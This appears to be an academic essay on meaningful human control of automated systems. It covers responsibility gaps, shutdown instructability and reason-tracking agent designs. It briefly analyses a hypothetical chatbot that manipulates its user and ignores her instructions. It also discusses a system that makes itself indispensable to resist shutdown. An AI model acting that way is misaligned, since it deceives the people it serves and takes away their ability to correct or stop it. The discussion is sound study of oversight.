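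A hypothetical automated bus on a steep hill has two braking systems, one operated by software and the other by the driver, and it stops in time only if both brake. Neither brakes, and the bus hits a cyclist. Neither the software nor the driver could have prevented the collision by braking, because the other might not have braked. Neither is therefore counterfactually responsible, which leaves a responsibility gap. Naumov (2026) gives a similar example in *Responsible Mechanism Design*, where two self-driving lorries avoid a collision only if one slows down and the other keeps its speed.

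The gap gets smaller if the driver can see whether the software has braked before she chooses:

| Software | Driver | Result | Responsible if they choose together | Responsible if the driver chooses second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Brakes | No collision | – | – |
| Brakes | Does not brake | Collision | Nobody | Driver |
| Does not brake | Brakes | Collision | Nobody | Nobody |
| Does not brake | Does not brake | Collision | Nobody | Nobody |

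If the software has braked, the driver can now guarantee that the bus stops. Jiang and Naumov (2025) point out in *Higher-Order Responsibility* that give-way signs and similar traffic rules also make drivers decide one after another, which makes it possible to hold a specific driver responsible. But ordering the decisions cannot completely close the gap on the hill, because the driver cannot stop the bus once the software has failed to brake.

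The software's failure to brake made the collision certain, so calling this a gap may seem strange. STIT logic has a form of responsibility for making an outcome certain, *responsibility for seeing to it*, which many people would find more natural here. Naumov counts an agent as responsible if either form applies. By that standard, the software is responsible whenever it does not brake, and the bus case has no gap as long as software can be a responsible agent.

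### Responsibility for the gap

Even without this second form, somebody may be responsible for nobody being responsible. Jiang and Naumov call this *second-order responsibility*. Their example is a conference paper that nobody reviewed. If the organisers assigned a reviewer, that reviewer is responsible. If they did not, there is a gap, and the person in charge of assigning reviewers is second-order responsible. If that person was ill and had no replacement, there is a second-order gap.

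For the bus, let s mean that the software brakes and d that the driver brakes. The bus avoids a collision if s ∧ d. The driver, who chooses second, is responsible if there is a collision and she could have prevented it given what the software had done, which simplifies to

s ∧ ¬d.

The software is never responsible, because it cannot guarantee s ∧ d by itself. The gap contains every collision for which the driver is not responsible:

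¬(s ∧ d) ∧ ¬(s ∧ ¬d) = ¬s.

The gap occurs exactly when the software doesn't brake. The software could have guaranteed, by braking, that the driver would be responsible for any collision, so it is second-order responsible for every outcome in the gap.

In *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, Shi (2023), who introduced this hierarchy of gaps, applies it to a real case. Barry Beach was serving a 100-year sentence in Montana for murder, and in 2014 his attorney petitioned for clemency. The governor could grant it only if the state's parole board recommended it, so Beach could go free only if both agreed, just as the bus stops only if both brake. The board had made clear that it would refuse, but the governor was in favour. Legislators then introduced a bill to let the governor decide alone.

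In Shi's model, if the legislature rejects the bill and the board refuses clemency, nobody is responsible for Beach staying in prison. But the legislature and the board are each responsible for this gap, because the legislature could have passed the bill and the board could have recommended clemency. In reality, Montana's House of Representatives approved the bill in January 2015, and the governor freed Beach that November.

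Shi's version of responsibility for seeing to it requires an agent to have been able to guarantee the outcome from the beginning. The board meets this requirement when it refuses clemency in the model without the legislature. It no longer does once the legislature is added, because the legislature could have taken away the board's veto. The board's refusal has the same effect in both versions, so it is hard to accept that an earlier choice by somebody else should remove this responsibility. Starting the model earlier can therefore create a responsibility gap here, although it made tracing too easy in the epistemic model of the car.

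### What the 2025 results mean for an engineer

Jiang and Naumov prove two results about procedures in which each agent acts once, in a fixed order, and sees all the earlier choices. The first is that a procedure with n agents has no gap of order n, provided that the agents could have avoided the harm at all. They illustrate it with three factories that each have 20 kg of a pollutant, when 15 kg is enough to kill the fish in a river. The factories decide in the order A, B, C:

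- if only C pollutes, C is responsible;
- if B pollutes and A does not, B is second-order responsible;
- if A pollutes, A is third-order responsible.

This means that some agent in a three-agent procedure will always be responsible at order 1, 2 or 3. Shi had proved a similar result for more general procedures, but in this setting that result guarantees a responsible agent only by order 7 for three agents and order 1,023 for ten.

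The guarantee offers limited reassurance because the order of responsibility depends on who could still interfere and does not measure how much anyone contributed. Factory A polluted the river and killed the fish just as surely as C would have, so a court would presumably start with A. But A gets third-order responsibility because it chose first and could not rule out that the others would pollute.

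The second result is about how hard it is to check whether responsibility up to order d closes the gap. The *polynomial hierarchy* sorts problems by how often they alternate between "for every" and "there is". For d = 1, the check is whether, for every harmful course of events, there is an agent with an action that would have prevented the harm for every later choice by the others. This check has three layers, and each further order of responsibility adds two. Jiang and Naumov prove that the problem is complete for level 2d + 1, so it is as hard as any problem at that level. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) shows that checking for a first-order gap and for shared responsibility together is, surprisingly, only a level-2 problem.

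These results apply when a short formula describes the procedure. If every course of events is listed instead, the check is simple, and Shi's method takes time proportional to the size of the decision tree times the length of the formula being checked. But ten yes-or-no decisions give 1,024 courses of events, and 40 give about 1.1 trillion. An engineer could check the bus by hand and a modest handover procedure on a laptop. For a large network of vehicles and operators, she should not expect a method that is fast in every case, although the structure of a particular network might make the check much easier.

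### Counting only the humans

All these results let a machine be the responsible agent, but tracing requires a human. Naumov mentions that systems with AI agents may need to restrict accountability to proper moral agents. This restriction can reopen a gap that the theorem had closed.

On the hill, the software was second-order responsible whenever it failed to brake. If only the driver can be responsible, nobody is responsible for the gap at any order, because the driver chooses after the software and can do nothing about a gap that already exists. The theorem no longer helps, because the software, like the weather, now affects the outcome but cannot be responsible for it.

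A procedure can fail in the same way even if it has no first-order gap. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) describes one AI agent that runs six factories on three lakes. Each factory must pollute one of two lakes, and the fish in a lake die if four factories pollute it. The agent can always spread the pollution evenly, so it is responsible whenever the fish die, and the procedure has no gap. If only humans can be held responsible, every outcome in which fish die is in the gap, because no human is responsible for it.

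Shi compares autonomous agents and their designers to children and their guardians, whose secondary responsibility matters when the child cannot properly be blamed. Jiang and Naumov suggest in a footnote that responsibility for artificial agents should, for now, probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. The formal model can support this only if those people had a relevant choice. Suppose the bus's designer could have made the brakes strong enough for either one to stop the bus alone. With those brakes, the driver would have been responsible for any collision, because she could have prevented it by braking. By choosing the weaker brakes, the designer becomes second-order responsible for the responsibility gap that occurs when the software does not brake. If no stronger brakes existed and the designer had no other relevant choice, the gap remains.

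If she could also have refused to release the bus, she is first-order responsible for every collision. Giving her this option closes the human gap as easily as starting the epistemic model at the car's release did.

Mohsen and Naumov's main results suggest a better way to ensure that a human is responsible. They define *k-oversight* as having at least k responsible agents for every harmful outcome. In their example, two agents that each run three of the six factories can each prevent the harm, which gives two-oversight. If a procedure includes m machines, (m + 1)-oversight guarantees that at least one human is responsible for every harm. The bus with two strong brakes has two-oversight and one machine, so it meets this condition.

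They also prove that if redistributing the decisions can achieve k-oversight at all, k agents are enough, and that an algorithm given the full map of decisions can find a suitable distribution in polynomial time. When k = 1, the single agent could be a human, but the proofs don't account for whether she could make the decisions in time. On the road, the algorithm might assign her a choice that software has to make in a fraction of a second.

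### More people to blame

Jiang and Naumov call shared responsibility *diffusion* and see it as a problem, because it can lead to a circle of blame or to bystanders who each leave action to someone else. Mohsen and Naumov treat the same overlap as a safety net. Both effects are plausible for the bus with two strong brakes. A second brake can save the cyclist when the first fails, but a driver who trusts the software may stop paying attention. The number of responsible agents does not show which effect is larger.

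In Naumov's model of the Uber crash in Arizona, the driver can stop the car or pass control to the autopilot, which can stop the car or pass control back. Both have a strategy to prevent the pedestrian's death, so both are counterfactually responsible. To remove this diffusion of responsibility, Naumov proposes that the driver, not the autopilot, should decide when she takes over. She alone would then be responsible for a collision that happened after she took control.

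That seems fair for someone who chose to take over. But in the redesigned model, the driver is also counterfactually responsible for crashes that the autopilot causes, as long as she had an earlier opportunity to take over and drive safely. The autopilot no longer has a strategy that guarantees safety, because she might take over and crash, so it is not counterfactually responsible even for its own mistakes. It is still responsible for seeing to the crash, but if we count only the responsibility of humans, the driver bears all of it. The redesign makes responsibility easier to assign, but it doesn't help a person monitoring automation notice a pedestrian.

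Removing shared responsibility can also concentrate power. A yes-or-no decision procedure has a responsibility gap if it can produce a result for which nobody is responsible. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, prove that when everyone can see all earlier choices, a procedure has no gap only if every course of events includes a point at which one agent alone can guarantee either result. They call such a procedure an *elected dictatorship*. The launch procedure for American Minuteman II missiles has a gap. The president must authorise a launch and two officers must turn their keys together, so all three are responsible for a launch, but nobody is responsible if it does not happen.

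Most people would accept that gap in exchange for the protection of two keys. If a collision is the only undesirable outcome, no dictator is needed. On the bus, the driver and the software each have a brake strong enough to guarantee safety, though neither can guarantee a crash.

### Ability without knowledge

Naumov and Tao apply the lesson of the truck case to whole procedures, holding an agent responsible for an outcome only if the agent knew how to prevent it. In 2017, authorities in England settled a tied council election by drawing straws. Without this knowledge requirement, the candidate who drew would have been responsible for picking the losing straw.

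Requiring knowledge can only remove people from the list of those who are first-order responsible. A manufacturer might pass a test that requires only that the driver could have pressed the right button, but fail one that also requires her to have known which button it was. Naumov observes that withholding information from selected agents can make them not responsible. He sees this as a tool for reducing diffusion of responsibility, but using it on drivers or safety staff would conflict with the designers' duty not to make a pilot's check impossible or unduly difficult.

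The ability condition is also too strict because it requires a strategy that guarantees safety. The designer who skipped the night tests could have made a collision less likely by running them, but not impossible. If testing was her only alternative, she is not counterfactually responsible, even if she knew exactly how dangerous the car was. The condition would therefore excuse almost anyone who makes a complex system a little less safe than it should be.

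*Best-effort responsibility*, which Mohsen and Naumov describe, avoids this because it depends on whether the agent failed to take the most effective action available. In their example, three people vote by secret ballot on whether to spare a cat, and all three vote to kill it. No single vote could have saved the cat or guaranteed its death, but each voter is responsible for not voting to spare it. By the same reasoning, the driver is responsible when she and the software choose at the same time and neither brakes. Mohsen and Naumov caution that it isn't clear what counts as a best effort when agents act in sequence, as designers, operators and drivers usually do.

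Ability alone is therefore not a sufficient criterion for tracing. It includes people who had no idea what would help and leaves out people who knowingly made harm more likely. Adding other conditions, however, may make some responsibility gaps impossible to close. In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) prove within their own causal model that, when humans and machines in a group affect each other through feedback and machine autonomy is above a certain level, responsibility cannot always be fully allocated without assigning some agent more than it could foresee. Checking ability is still useful before deployment, when an engineer can correct a lack of it, for example by giving the driver a stronger brake.

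## Must the machine be given human moral reasons?

Tracking requires a car to respond to its driver's reasons, but a stronger brake only lets the driver act on them herself. There is a simple argument that a machine can respond to human reasons only if somebody gives it those reasons in a form it can process.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to the room's temperature but not its humidity. Checking a thermometer requires measuring the temperature in some other way, changing it and seeing whether the mercury moves. Similarly, to verify that a car responds to a cyclist's discomfort, an engineer needs a variable for the discomfort as well as one for the car's behaviour, so someone has to write the reason down.

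But the person who needs the written reason is the tester. Let F stand for the facts, R for the human reasons and A for what the car does. The car's software might process the reasons itself:

A = f(F, R).

Or an engineer might judge what the reasons require and turn her conclusion into a setting θ, such as a following distance:

θ = g(R), A = f(F, θ).

A can depend on R either way. With a setting, the car contains only a number, so the test has to include the engineer, who may take weeks to change that number. The argument from testing therefore does not settle how much of R belongs inside the machine, and existing designs range from nearly all of it to none.

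### Reasons as rules

The Delft planner represents reasons inside the machine as weighted functions. So did the 2020 control score, whose paper calls many of its formulas and parameters arbitrary. Another approach uses rules that allow exceptions. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) applies a logic developed by the philosopher John Horty to a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards.

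Their agent delivers packages in a simple simulated world with two shores and a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown after a while unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent steps onto a part of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person in. It has two rules:

- if someone is on the bridge, wait;
- if someone is drowning, rescue them.

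A rule is *triggered* when its condition is true, and *defeated* when a triggered rule with higher priority contradicts it. The agent looks for a *proper scenario*, a set containing exactly the rules that are triggered, undefeated and consistent with the rest of the set. Sometimes there is more than one:

| Situation | Priority between the rules | Proper scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is on the bridge | Any | {wait} |
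| Someone is drowning | Any | {rescue} |
| Both, and the agent can do both | Any | {wait, rescue} |
| Both, and the person on the bridge blocks the way | Rescue is higher | {rescue} |
| Both, and the person on the bridge blocks the way | None | {wait} and {rescue} |

In the last case the agent picks one of the two at random. The software then removes every action that doesn't fit the chosen scenario, and the agent takes the remaining action with the highest expected reward.

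A "moral judge" corrects the agent by reporting what it should have done and why, for example "rescue, because someone was drowning". The agent adds this rule if it is missing and ranks it above every rule it had acted on in that scenario. This can make the agent rank rules that nobody has compared. Suppose it knows only a rule to keep an ambulance lane clear, and follows it by pushing someone off a bridge. The judge replies that it should have waited. Waiting now outranks keeping the lane clear, so the agent might later block an ambulance while it waits.

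The step from facts and rules to permitted actions is completely formal. People make the moral judgements beforehand, when they decide which facts to label as relevant and which moves count as "rescuing", and afterwards, when they act as judge. The rules also don't include probabilities. If rescue has priority, the agent will push the person on the bridge into the water to reach the one who is drowning. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) considers this arguably sound reasoning, but most people would first want to know how likely the agent was to save both.

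Dargasz built a prototype agent, and in the first experiments it learned the intended rules and followed them. Another program, which applied fixed rules, judged the agent's behavior and corrected it. The experiments are therefore evidence that an agent can learn another party's rules from corrections, but they don't test whether the rules are good or whether real people would correct the agent consistently.

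Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, put the same logic into an architecture that can surround almost any AI agent. A moral module determines which types of action are permissible, the agent chooses among them, and a guard blocks any action outside those types. In their example, a therapy assistant has rules to protect sensitive data and follow a patient's stated wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The only rule that applies protects his location, so the assistant does nothing. A "moral advisor", who could be a human overseer or a committee, then adds a rule to report foreseeable harm and ranks it above data protection.

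If the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene, the rule about reporting conflicts with the rule about wishes. Nobody has ranked the two rules, so the moral module permits the assistant to follow either one. The agent's ordinary decision-making component then makes the choice, and it might consider the goals of the therapy or the chance that intervening would succeed. The architecture therefore leaves the hardest moral question in the example to a component with no moral rules of its own, at least until the advisor settles it. Jahn and colleagues report two proof-of-concept implementations, but they are still developing the full architecture and have not yet studied how well it incorporates advice from real overseers.

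### Limits on where the machine may run

People can also handle most of the moral reasons themselves and restrict the machine instead. A car's *operational design domain* is the conditions, such as types of road and weather, for which its makers designed the automation. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extend this to a *moral operational design domain*, which also covers where the system ought to operate. For example, people can use a hammer as a weapon, but they ought to use it only on nails.

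Suppose a town bans automated driving past a school when children are arriving or leaving. The car needs only a map and a clock to obey, and an engineer can check the formula

G(automated → ¬(school zone ∧ school hours)).

The council's reason might be that children run into the road, or that their parents never agreed to the risk. The car's software encodes neither reason, but the car's behaviour changes if the council changes its mind and redraws the boundary.

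Drawing the boundary of a system's moral domain takes moral judgement, but once drawn, the boundary can be stated formally. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect moral boundaries to stay blurred, because people disagree and many moral considerations cannot be quantified. They therefore reject a yes-or-no check of whether a system is inside its moral domain. People have to be able to decide when the system should cross the boundary, and whether to use AI at all. A formula like the one above can represent only the part of the domain that people have settled.

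The moral domain is one of four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose for systems under meaningful human control. The others are:

- people and AI have compatible representations of the situation and of each other's abilities;
- people have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility;
- explicit links connect the AI's actions to decisions by people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

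Under this approach, the representations that people and the machine share should include the human reasons that matter in the domain. Designers have to decide, for instance, whether a car needs only a pedestrian's position and path or also the person's age and intentions. In another example, software scores job applicants from video interviews, and the applicants, the employer and the software all need to use the same definition of "competence".

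The property about ability and authority could be written as

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

A manager who approves the software's shortlist without assessing anyone has more authority than ability. The inequality is a useful warning, although its three quantities have no common scale.

The explicit links have to work in both directions. Someone who makes a morally significant decision should know at the time that she is responsible for it, and an investigator should be able to find the decisions that led to any outcome. Software can check that a log of decisions exists, but not that the person who made an entry understood it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this two-way requirement may be stronger than the original tracing condition.

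### Obedience to an instruction

A machine might need no reasons at all if it simply stopped when told to. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define *shutdown instructability* with a structural causal model. Let H = 0 if the human asks for a shutdown, S = 0 if the system shuts down, and U be the value of the outcome to the human, with 0 as a neutral level. The definition has three conditions:

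- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If we set the instruction to "shut down", the system certainly shuts down.
- **Vigilance:** the human asks for a shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, she would expect continuing to be worse than stopping.
- **Caution:** E[U if S = 0] ≥ 0. On average, shutting down doesn't leave the human below the neutral level.

The "do" in the first condition extends it to instructions that the human would never in fact give. The caution condition rules out a system that makes itself indispensable. A car that drove onto a railway crossing and then offered to stop there would be obedient, but the human could hardly accept the offer. Carey and Everitt prove that if all three conditions hold, the expected value to the human is at least 0.

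Suppose a remote operator can stop a car, and stopping is worth 0. Continuing is worth 1 if the trip goes well and −20 if the car meets a hazard it cannot detect, which has a probability of 10%. The expected value of continuing is

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1,

so a vigilant operator stops the car. If arriving is worth 10, the result is 7, and she can let it drive on. An engineer can check obedience without knowing which of these values is right, but not vigilance. Carey and Everitt accept that vigilance and caution are "value-laden" in this way, because both definitions contain the human's true utility function. Obedience isn't, though somebody still has to say what counts as a shutdown for a system that runs an electricity grid or has passed its work to other agents.

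They contrast this with *shutdown alignment*, in which the system shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates its user and does the opposite of what she says, but still stops at the right times because it has worked out what she really wants. If she comes to care simply about having her instructions followed, the chatbot will fail her. Giving a machine accurate knowledge of people's values therefore does not guarantee that they can control it.

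Shutdown instructability is a joint property of the system and a particular human operator. The machine receives only her decision to stop or continue, so her reasons affect its behaviour only while she is paying attention. Shutdown instructability is also a very coarse form of tracking. The operator can stop the car behind the cyclist, but she cannot tell it to wait because of the law or to drop back for the cyclist's comfort.

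### Reasons in ordinary language

With language models, people can write their reasons down. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine the head of a research group whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. The agent would save her no time if she approved every reply, but she would discover some problems too late if she looked only at general patterns. During one week, the agent might have a good reason for declining each meeting but still turn away mostly students who need supervision, because their requests arrive at short notice.

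A human assistant would learn a person's priorities through training and conversation. Baum and colleagues argue that nobody can rely on this with an AI agent, so the person has to state her reasons in advance in a *normative agenda*. The agenda covers the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back to her. She later inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

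The agenda can be a prompt or a policy document, provided it keeps the structure of reasons. Its reasons have exceptions, as Horty's rules do. For example, the agent may decline unsolicited requests from journalists, but not if the journalist is also a long-standing collaborator. A bare list of rules would lack this structure even if it gave the right result in every case.

Very little of this is formal, but a tester can edit a written agenda and check whether the agent's decisions change. Suppose the agent declined 30 of 40 student requests last week. The head of the group adds a sentence giving supervision priority over interviews and replays the same messages. If the agent still declines 30, the new sentence probably has no effect. Unlike CARE-Drive's comparison, this test changes a single reason. It has to cover a week of decisions because the problem can't be seen in any single refusal.

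Moral judgement enters when she writes the agenda, and again when the model interprets it. The model's interpretation is a weak point. Baum and colleagues cite evidence that language models do well on tidy ethical examples but struggle to pick out what matters morally in a messy situation. They also warn that documents and inspection records can create an illusion of control. If current technology can't support proper oversight of a high-risk agent, they think people should wait to deploy it.

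### Motives and facts

Philosophers also disagree about what kind of reason a system should track. Veluwenkamp (2022) distinguishes *motivating* reasons, the beliefs and desires a person acts on, from *normative* reasons, the facts that count in favour of an action. Suppose Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. The agents that use Horty's logic and the 2026 account of oversight are explicitly designed around normative reasons.

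Normative reasons and a person's motives need different tests. If a robot packs Alida's bag, a tester would change her beliefs about the weather to find out whether the robot tracks her motives, and change the weather itself to find out whether it tracks normative reasons. A robot that always did as she expected would pass the first test but fail the second.

The Delft group often described reasons as intentions, plans or anything else that motivates behaviour. Veluwenkamp argues that this is a mistake, because theories of responsibility such as Fischer and Ravizza's are about normative reasons. An addict with irresistible cravings acts on very strong motives but lacks control, because she cannot respond to the good reasons she has to stop. Veluwenkamp would keep the proximity scale but place normative reasons on it, since people can be wrong about their distant plans as well as their immediate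 intentions.

His reading also changes the verdict on the commander who uses a weapon for an unlawful attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven counted the weapon as under meaningful human control because it follows her motives. If tracking concerns normative reasons, the weapon fails the tracking condition. This result fits the word "relevant" better, but something else must then explain why she is still culpable.

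Kozlovski objects that a machine that tracked only normative reasons would sometimes be overbearing. A car might rightly refuse to help its passenger run over a neighbour's flower bed. But if a gambling addict asks it to take him to a casino, where he will bet his child's college fund, it seems wrong for the car to refuse, even though his decision is terrible. A moral operational design domain could solve this by excluding the choice of destination from what the car evaluates. Veluwenkamp could also reply that a person's right to choose where to go itself counts in favour of taking him there, although someone would then have to decide how much that right weighs against the child's interests.

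### Reasons that hold for everyone

Normative reasons create a further problem if they are *agent-neutral*, meaning that they apply to everyone in the same way. If a car should brake because hitting a pedestrian would cause suffering, that is a reason for its designer, its operator and everybody else. By contrast, "because she is my mother" is an *agent-relative* reason to visit someone. Classical utilitarianism holds that all moral reasons are agent-neutral.

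Veluwenkamp builds an argument on this distinction:

1. An account of meaningful human control should identify who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. Tracking plays an important role in identifying that person.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot play that role, because the reasons belong to no one in particular.

The account is therefore incompatible with any moral theory that makes all reasons agent-neutral. The causal equations illustrate the third premise. An engineer can establish that the car brakes when the risk to a pedestrian rises, but the variable for risk doesn't identify anyone.

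Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Supporters of the account could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would rule out some popular moral theories. They could define tracking in terms of motives, which always belong to someone, but then they would lose the support of the theories of responsibility they started from. He prefers the third option, which is to give up the second premise and let tracing alone determine who is responsible.

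Alasti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, suggests that a system can respond to agent-neutral reasons and still be a person's own if that person takes responsibility for it through a social process. This draws on Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition, which does not require a person to be the only one with a given reason. The process would have to be demanding, however, since the simulator studies suggest that drivers may accept responsibility just because they are told it is theirs.

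In their 2026 account of oversight, Baum and colleagues try to keep a role for tracking. They argue that the reasons in an agenda belong to someone because they come from her roles. Confidentiality might matter to everyone, but the head of the research group has a duty of confidentiality as a member of her institution and a duty to mentor as a supervisor. Her role also makes her *answerable* for harm that falls within it, even if she did nothing wrong. If the agent sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, she owes an explanation, and people should blame her only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. If her agenda was sound and the software failed to follow it, the provider also owes an explanation.

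This works well for one person and her assistant, the only kind of case that Baum and colleagues claim to cover. It is less convincing for a car, because designers, operators and legislators all have roles that require them to protect cyclists. The car's behaviour would vary with that shared reason in the same way whichever of them was responsible. Even in the research group, her role already identifies her as the responsible person, and the agent's responsiveness adds little. It therefore seems best to adopt Veluwenkamp's preferred solution and use tracking to assess whether a system responds to the right things, and tracing to establish who must answer for it. This division also explains how the commander can be culpable although her weapon fails to track.

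### More than one defensible answer

Even when people agree on every relevant reason, those reasons may not determine what to do. Kozlovski calls this *reasons underdetermination* and borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career has to be better, but they are hardly equal either. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would make law the better choice, and it usually doesn't.

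This causes trouble for any checker that accepts only one right answer. Take 100 invented traffic scenes. In 60 of them, the reasons clearly favour one choice, either waiting or overtaking. In the other 40, both are defensible. Half of the cyclists wear red. Three cars choose correctly in all 60 clear scenes and differ only in the other 40. The table gives their scores when the answer key for those 40 scenes accepts only overtaking, only waiting, or either.

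| What the car does in the 40 open scenes | Key: overtake | Key: wait | Key: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always waits | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Tosses a coin | About 80 | About 80 | 100 |
| Overtakes only cyclists in red | 80 | 80 | 100 |

The consistent car scores 60 or 100 depending on who wrote the answer key, and with one of the keys it scores lower than a coin flip. Accepting either answer removes this dependence, but the checker then fails to detect the car that responds to the colour of a jacket. To detect it, the tester would need to add pairs of scenes that differ only in jacket colour and require the same decision in both.

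Underdetermination also complicates the idea that behaviour should vary with reasons. After 70 seconds behind the cyclist, the driver has a slightly stronger reason to overtake than after 60, but waiting may still be defensible. A fair test therefore has to strengthen a reason until it clearly outweighs the opposing reasons.

Kozlovski argues that the existing proposals don't solve the problem. Normative reasons and the reasons inside a moral domain can also fail to decide between options. Giving each reason a number for its place on the proximity scale would produce an answer, but it would assume a unit of measurement that may not exist. Kozlovski finds it absurd to calculate the ideal response to a mutiny by soldiers who haven't been paid, when a commander might reasonably either negotiate with them or punish them.

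Agents built on Horty's logic at least make the problem visible, because they can return two proper scenarios. The package-delivery agent then chooses at random, which is sensible if the options are equal but harder to defend if they are merely different. Software might, for example, recommend patient A over patient B for an organ when the reasons don't settle whose claim is stronger. The doctor has to explain the choice to B. "A is younger" is not an adequate explanation if other reasons favoured B just as seriously, and listing only the reasons for A hides the fact that the software could have recommended B. This weakens tracing, since the doctor cannot properly answer for a decision if she doesn't know how it was made.

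Kozlovski describes two ways people deal with such choices. They can adopt a more precise version of a vague standard, or, as the philosopher Ruth Chang proposes, they can commit themselves to one option, which creates a new reason for it. A machine has no obvious standing to make such a commitment on other people's behalf. For everyday driving, a public body could choose a default, such as waiting, and publish it as a choice. The checker could then legitimately expect one answer. For organs, the software would do better to report that the reasons are open and leave the decision to the doctors, even though this makes the software less useful.

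### The machine as one part of the system

In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the system that must respond to reasons includes people, institutions and surroundings as well as the machine. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask whether every AI system has to be morally sensitive, and they answer largely in terms of training, procedures and the division of authority.

This view is right about many machines. The signal at a pedestrian crossing contains a timer but nothing resembling a moral reason. If older residents complain that they can't cross in time, the council lengthens the green phase. The signal and the council together respond to the residents' reason, and adding a theory of fairness to the signal would hardly improve it.

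The car behind the cyclist is different because nobody has time to adjust it during the encounter, and no council could list every scene in advance. The relevant people can respond on its behalf only if they act before the harm occurs. Without this time limit, the whole-system view would count almost any system as responsive, since almost any system responds to complaints eventually. Tesla, for example, took about a year to stop drivers from playing video games in moving cars. A useful test would change a reason and measure whether the behaviour changes in time to prevent the harm, counting both the people's response time and the machine's.

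Adding people doesn't guarantee that the system responds, either. Carey and Everitt's definition isn't met if the human stops paying attention, even if the machine follows every instruction. Similarly, an agenda doesn't help the head of the research group if she never revises it.

What the machine needs depends on what "reason" means. If normative reasons are facts, the car has to detect the ones that matter within seconds, such as that a cyclist is wobbling or has had a car close behind for several minutes. It doesn't need to contain an explanation of why a frightened cyclist matters. Legislators and designers can make that judgement and build it into the car as a rule, limit or setting, provided they can still change it when they find they were wrong.
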